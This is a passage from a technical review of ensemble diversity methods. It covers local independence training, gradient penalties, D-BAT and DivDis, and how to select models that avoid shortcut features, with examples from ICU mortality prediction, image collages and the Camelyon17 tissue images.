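*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* gives the size of the full dataset as 1,053,490 patient visits, but MIMIC-III doesn't contain nearly that many. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, count 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 intensive-care stays among adults. The mortality study selected patients using the method of Ghassemi, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting intervention onset in the ICU with switching state space models*, whose cohort had 36,050 patients. For a cohort of that size, 1,053,490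 rows would be about 29 per patient.

Each row is most likely one moment in a patient's stay. Nurses recorded vital signs roughly every hour, and other researchers routinely divide the records by hour. Wang, McDermott and colleagues (2019) built a tool that splits each stay into hourly intervals, and *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) obtained 2,596,604 hourly records from 18,472 patients.

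Two readings from the same patient an hour apart are nearly identical, so a million such rows carry much less information than a million separate visits would. Patients with long stays also count for more than patients with short ones. If the 1,000 training cases were also single rows, they may represent fewer than 1,000 patients. A random split that ignored patient identity could put the same patient in both the training and the test data, which would raise every method's scores. None of this obviously favours LIT over NCL, but it makes the absolute scores harder to interpret.

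### Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen

The group also examined the intensive-care models individually, returning to the purpose of the 2017 and 2018 papers. For each model, they plotted the input gradients over many patients to show whether increasing a measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk of death.

Ordinary networks consistently linked high blood urea nitrogen to higher risk. That makes medical sense, because the kidneys normally clear this waste product and a high level can mean they are failing. Creatinine, another waste product, also builds up when the kidneys fail, but the same networks tended to link high creatinine to somewhat lower risk, which confused the clinicians who saw the plots. In the LIT ensemble, one model linked high creatinine to higher risk, while other models relied more on different measurements.

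This happens because the two measurements overlap, so a model can use either, or overuse one and correct for it with the other. If every patient's urea level $b$ equals their creatinine level $c$ after rescaling, the scores $1.5b-0.5c$ and $0.5b+1.5c$ rank all patients in the same order, although creatinine has a negative weight in the first and a positive weight in the second. An ordinary network may learn the first, and one cannot tell from its accuracy that the negative weight is arbitrary.

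The two scores also have perpendicular gradients, since $1.5\times0.5-0.5\times1.5=0$. Any accurate linear score perpendicular to the first must give creatinine a positive weight, because its two weights must have the same sign to be perpendicular and a positive sum to rank the patients correctly. In this simplified case, then, the expected sign returns because of geometry. Its return shows that the data permit either sign for creatinine's weight, and a clinician still has to supply the fact that high creatinine indicates higher risk.

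That is an improvement over a single model, whose strange weight might look like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. But the evidence that LIT helps people see such things comes from informal discussions with two clinicians. Ross and colleagues did not test whether clinicians made better decisions with the separate models, or whether they could have found the overlap more easily by checking the correlation between the two measurements.

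Averaging the models would have hidden the finding. The average of the two scores above is $b+0.5c$, an ordinary mixture with no puzzling sign to reveal the ambiguity. The two-feature example shows the problem more starkly. If one model uses $x$, the other uses $y$, and their probabilities change equally steeply, averaging the probabilities puts the boundary exactly at $x+y=0$, which is the dense combination that LIT was meant to separate. When the true rule is "$x>0$", the ensemble is no more accurate on the full square than the diagonal model, whereas a person who picks the right member gets every case right. The change of aim in 2020 therefore loses part of the benefit of separate rules, but it means no one has to choose between them.

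### When diversity costs accuracy

Ross and colleagues hypothesize that LIT has no inherent trade-off between diversity and accuracy, apart from any the dataset imposes. They are right about the method in this sense: if the data allow two accurate rules with perpendicular gradients, such as "$x>0$" and "$y>0$", both terms of the loss can reach their minimum together. This cannot happen with NCL, because its reward for diversity depends on the same predictions that the labels fix.

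A dataset can support at most as many locally independent models as it has features, and may support far fewer. If the training points surround the decision boundary so closely that they determine it, the dataset supports only one model. Most real datasets presumably fall somewhere between these extremes.

Adding a third model to the two-feature example exceeds the limit. The lowest total squared cosine that three accurate linear rules can reach is 1, for instance with "$x>0$", "$y>0$" and the diagonal. Three rules whose boundaries are 60 degrees apart have a total of only 0.75, but at least one of them must give a feature a negative weight and misclassify some training points. With a large enough $\lambda$, training will still favor such rules because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added errors.

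In the experiments too, the average accuracy of the individual LIT models fell as the penalty grew. An ensemble can offset some of that loss if the models' errors become less correlated, so its accuracy need not fall at once. But someone who picks one model to use alone gets the full drop in accuracy. In the intensive-care study, the best penalty for LIT also depended on the number of models, so a developer has to tune the two together.

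NCL was more fragile in that study. Slightly above its best setting, its predictions quickly became no better than guessing. The squared-error rule shows how this can happen. When $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the push away from the average is stronger than the pull toward the target, so any difference between two models grows with every step. In LIT, the squared cosine can never exceed 1, which limits the benefit of separating two models.

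LIT worked well with rectifier activations, whose output keeps rising in a roughly straight line as the input grows, but behaved inconsistently with sigmoid and tanh activations, whose outputs level off. Ross and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how these networks extrapolate. Because angles depend on the units in which features are measured, developers should also standardize the features before training. Standardized features can still carry overlapping information, as urea and creatinine do. Training took about 1.5 times as long as random restarts, a modest increase for the small networks in these experiments.

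## What other groups found when they tested and replaced the method (2021 to 2026)

The Harvard group had separated rules that were equally easy to learn. From 2021, other researchers took up a harder case, in which one rule is much easier to learn than the rest. A network then tends to use the simplest sufficient feature and ignore the others, which researchers call simplicity bias. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. They argue that the problem is worse for harder tasks, because more shortcuts are simpler than the real rule.

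### The four-tile test

Their main test uses collages of four image tiles: a handwritten 0 or 1, a 0 or 1 from a photographed house number, a pullover or coat, and a car or truck. In the training data, all four tiles match the label, so a model can use any of them. In each of four test sets, only one tile still matches the label and the other three are random. A model's accuracy on a test set therefore shows whether it uses the matching tile.

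Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks in the ordinary way from different random seeds, and the networks learned to use only the handwritten digit. Even the best of them scored about 50% on each of the other three tiles, no better than guessing, so changing the seed produced no useful variety.

They then penalised the dot product of the models' input gradients, which is closely related to Ross's squared cosine but also falls when the gradients merely shrink. With 32 models, the set included, for every tile, a model that used it well. The best model for each tile scored 95.6% on handwritten digits, 81.8% on house numbers, 69.2% on clothes and 61.1% on vehicles. The average across the four tiles was 73.7% with 8 models and 78.5% with 96, against a ceiling of 83.9% for networks trained on one informative tile at a time. The method needed many models because a large share of them still relied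 on the easier tiles.

The gains were smaller on ordinary photographs. In one dataset, models train on photographs of people doing six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and are tested on unusual ones, such as climbing on ice. The accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. Averaging all 64 models removed the need to pick one, and accuracy still rose from 63.1% to 66.1%. Teney and colleagues warn against expecting this elsewhere, because they attribute it to the more complex rules happening to work better on these photographs.

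### Keeping gradients on the data manifold

A year later Teney, Maxime Peyrard and Ehsan Abbasnejad adopted Ross's definition of local independence and ran the same test on the squared cosine. The table gives the results from *Predicting is not Understanding*, again averaging the best model's accuracy on each of the four test sets.

| Training method | Models | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 8 | 62.5% |
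| Squared cosine | 8 | 63.0% |
| Squared cosine | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Dot product | 8 | 64.2% |
| Dot product | 128 | 79.2% |
| Squared cosine and on-manifold penalty | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8% |
| The same, after fine-tuning and combination | 8 | 85.4% |
| Ceiling | | 85.5% |

If one model classifies the handwritten digit perfectly and every model guesses on the other tiles, the average is 62.5%. So with eight models, the squared cosine alone found almost nothing new. Maps of the input gradients showed that each model relied on one or a few pixels, much as Ross and colleagues had seen with raw digits. The dot product also did far worse with eight models than it had in 2021, which suggests that the outcome is sensitive to the details of the set-up.

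The remedy was a second penalty, which discourages gradients that point off the data manifold:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}} = \big\lVert \mathrm{proj}(\nabla f(x)) - \nabla f(x) \big\rVert^2 .
$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold. In the earlier example of two pixels $p$ and $q$ that are always equal, the rule "$p>0.5$" has the gradient $(1,0)$, whose projection onto the manifold is $(0.5,0.5)$, so the penalty is 0.5. The rule "$q>0.5$" incurs the same penalty. To avoid it, both gradients must point along $(1,1)$, and then the squared cosine between them is 1. Together, the two penalties rule out a pair of models that differ only on inputs off the manifold.

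Ross and colleagues had proposed a stricter method that measured independence only along the manifold. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad first tried this on small networks but could not get them to train, so they turned the restriction into a penalty. They learned the manifold with an autoencoder that compresses each collage to 24 numbers, close to their estimate of the data's true dimension. That dimension also limits how many independent models can exist, much more tightly than the number of pixels does. Sets of 4 to 24 models worked well, but the results broke down above 24.

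The researchers then fine-tuned the models without either penalty. To keep the models different, they assigned each pixel to the model with the largest gradient there and hid that pixel from the others. They combined the best models by merging the pixels assigned to them and training a new network on the result. Averaging the models' predictions, as the Harvard group had done in 2020, failed completely on the collages.

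The final 85.4% is almost at the ceiling, but the test conditions favoured the method. The autoencoder had access to the unlabelled test images, including combinations of tiles that never occur in the training data. The combination step used labelled examples from outside the training distribution to decide which models to merge. All the figures in the table also rely on oracle selection, meaning that the researchers reported whichever model did best on each test set, as if a perfect way of choosing existed. The 85.4% is the average score of four specialist models, and no single model achieves it.

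The same paper includes a medical test, Camelyon17, in which a model must tell tumour from normal tissue in microscope images from hospitals that were not in its training data. The researchers kept an existing network fixed and trained 12 linear classifiers on its output. The best classifier's accuracy on the new hospital rose from 68.4% with ordinary training to 74.6% with the squared cosine, 81.6% with the restriction to the manifold and 82.5% after fine-tuning and combination. The strict version that Ross and colleagues had proposed therefore worked for linear classifiers. Since the underlying network never changed, it must already have been extracting features that transfer to the new hospital, which the ordinary classifier was not using. These figures also assume oracle selection. The squared cosine produced worse models as well as better ones, so a model picked at random could be less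 accurate than one from ordinary training.

### Disagreement on unlabelled examples

Gradients describe a model only near the training points. Two methods from 2022 instead compare models' predictions on unlabelled examples from outside the training distribution.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train models one after another, as find-another-explanation did. In their method, D-BAT, the second model must fit the labels and disagree with the first on the unlabelled examples. If the two models give class 1 the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the added loss is

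$$
-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big).
$$

When the first model is 90% sure of class 1, the loss is 1.71 if the second model is equally sure of class 1 and 0.20 if it is equally sure of the opposite. On Camelyon17, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabelled images came from the test hospital, and to 88.8% when they came from a different one. (The starting point differs from the 68.4% above because the researchers trained different networks, so the gains are not directly comparable.)

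Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT can fail when the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images. The second model can then agree with the first on the training images and disagree with it on the unlabelled ones, without learning a new feature.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) also object to plain disagreement, because a model that always gives the opposite answer to another uses exactly the same features. Their method, DivDis, gives one network several outputs and minimises the mutual information between them on the unlabelled examples, so that knowing one output's answer doesn't help predict another's. They tested it on bird photographs, with a training set in which every waterbird appears against water and every landbird against land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8%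 for an ordinary ensemble and 33.4% for their own version of the 2021 gradient penalty.

That comparison puts the gradient penalty at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues trained only two models with each method, whereas Teney and colleagues had recommended dozens. DivDis also learned from unlabelled photographs of birds on the wrong background, which the gradient penalty does not use, so part of the gap comes from the extra data.

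In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed how much the unlabelled data matter. They varied the data and measured how often the shortcut gives the right answer on them. D-BAT rewards disagreement on every example, so it works best when the shortcut is always wrong there. DivDis rewards independence, so it works best when the shortcut is right half the time. Away from its best setting, either method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. A developer without labels cannot easily tell which setting applies.

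The choice of network mattered almost as much. The second-best combination of architecture and pretraining scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, and no combination was best on both datasets in that comparison. The choice of network also interacts with the choice of unlabelled data. In one experiment on D-BAT, a simple network scored 89.2% and a convolutional one 56.7%. After the researchers changed only the unlabelled data, the simple network scored 55.4% and the convolutional one 77.0%.

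Training more models did not make up for a poor choice of network. On the bird photographs, D-BAT with the second-best network scored 57.1% whether it trained two, three, four or five models. Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. If a test set has two examples and the right answer to both is A, three models could answer BB, AB and BA. Any two of them agree on at most one example, yet none gets more than one right. The proof extends to larger test sets, where a diverse set of nearly twice as many models as examples can contain no useful model. Diversity works in practice because the network already tends to learn sensible rules.

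These results concern methods that compare predictions, so they do not show that local independence training (LIT) has the same weaknesses. The finding about two models also does not apply to every dataset. The bird photographs have one known shortcut and one intended rule, but a collage has four rules, and separating them takes at least four models.

### Ordinary ensembles and language models

The 2020 version of the Harvard method uses an ensemble of different models in the hope that it will hold up better when conditions change. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this for ordinary ensembles of neural networks. When single networks' accuracy on shifted images is plotted against their accuracy on familiar ones, the points form nearly a straight line. An unusually robust ensemble would fall above that line, but the ensembles fell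 on it. They are more accurate than their members on shifted images, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on familiar images predicts, and a larger single network does equally well. Ensembles that mixed different architectures gave the same result.

None of these ensembles were trained with a penalty that pushes the models toward different features. Their members differed in random seed, architecture or similar ways, and the collage test shows that changing only the seed can produce little variety. The findings therefore weaken the general claim that ensembles are robust because they are diverse, but they do not test LIT. A direct test would train ensembles with the gradient penalty and check whether they rise above the line. The Harvard group's gains on extrapolation splits do not answer this, because the group compared LIT with other ensembles and not with a larger single network.

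A more recent thesis by Yunis begins with a small version of the collage, a handwritten digit beside a car or truck. Yunis trained a network, found the directions in its weights that mattered most, barred the next network from using them, and repeated this many times. Early networks used only the digit, but later ones came to depend heavily on the vehicle. Accuracy on held-out images fell as the networks relied less on the digit, the easier feature. The procedure resembles find-another-explanation, but it blocks directions in the weights instead of input features.

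The method did not scale to larger image networks, where its ensembles did no better than ones whose members differed only by chance. A different penalty, which pushes two networks to differ in which examples they treat as similar, beat these random ensembles by a substantial margin when Yunis trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal features. In language modelling, however, Yunis found no version of this penalty that beat random ensembles on out-of-distribution text, and two schemes that gave extra weight to selected words during training made no significant difference. These comparisons do not support the claim in the chapter's opening summary that the benefits extend to language modelling.

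### Choosing one of the models

Most of this work uses oracle selection, and there is a theoretical reason why it is hard to replace. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study when data can be used to tell stable features from shortcuts. They assume that the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and that all the relations are linear with Gaussian noise. Under these assumptions, if a shortcut's relation to the label is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the stable features.

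In the pneumonia case, comparing hospitals could reveal the asthma shortcut only if some hospitals did not send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care.

When environments do vary, the number of examples needed from each one is roughly proportional to

$$
\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2},
$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of stable dimensions, $E$ the number of environments and $\gamma$ a measure of how much the shortcuts vary. This holds if the variation exposes every shortcut direction. Halving the variation then quadruples the examples needed, so a few very different hospitals can be worth more than many similar ones. Even enough data may not be sufficient in practice. Under an assumption about the difficulty of a related search problem, Zhou and colleagues prove that in some cases an exhaustive search would find the stable features but no fast algorithm can.

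The Harvard methods use a single dataset that doesn't record which environment each example came from, so nothing in the data shows which accurate rules are more stable. The methods can list candidate rules, but choosing between them requires other information. Teney and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a developer can train the models first and choose between them later with whatever information becomes available, whether labelled examples or an expert's knowledge.

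A few labels can be enough to choose between models if they come from the right data. DivDis uses labels on the examples where its outputs disagree most, much as Ross and colleagues had suggested in 2017. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, and on pairs of digits and vehicles a single one was enough to find the better output. On Camelyon17, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, and found a 99.87% correlation between accuracy on them and accuracy on the rest. But the model that did best on one unfamiliar hospital was usually not the best on another, so a hospital would need labelled cases of its own.

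There is some evidence that a model chosen this way also does well on data that wasn't used to choose it. Teney and colleagues picked the model that did best on a set of paintings, then tested it on a separate set of photographs, where the task was to detect horses and people. Its AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.746 for the best ordinarily trained model picked the same way.

The other route, which the Harvard group began with, is to have an expert inspect the models. This is easy on the collages, since a map of the gradients shows which tile a model uses and the researchers know what each tile contains. It is harder on real images. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad also trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about photographs, and three of the models usually gave the same answer while relying on different parts of the picture. The researchers concede that a model may understand the task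 in a way that no human can follow.
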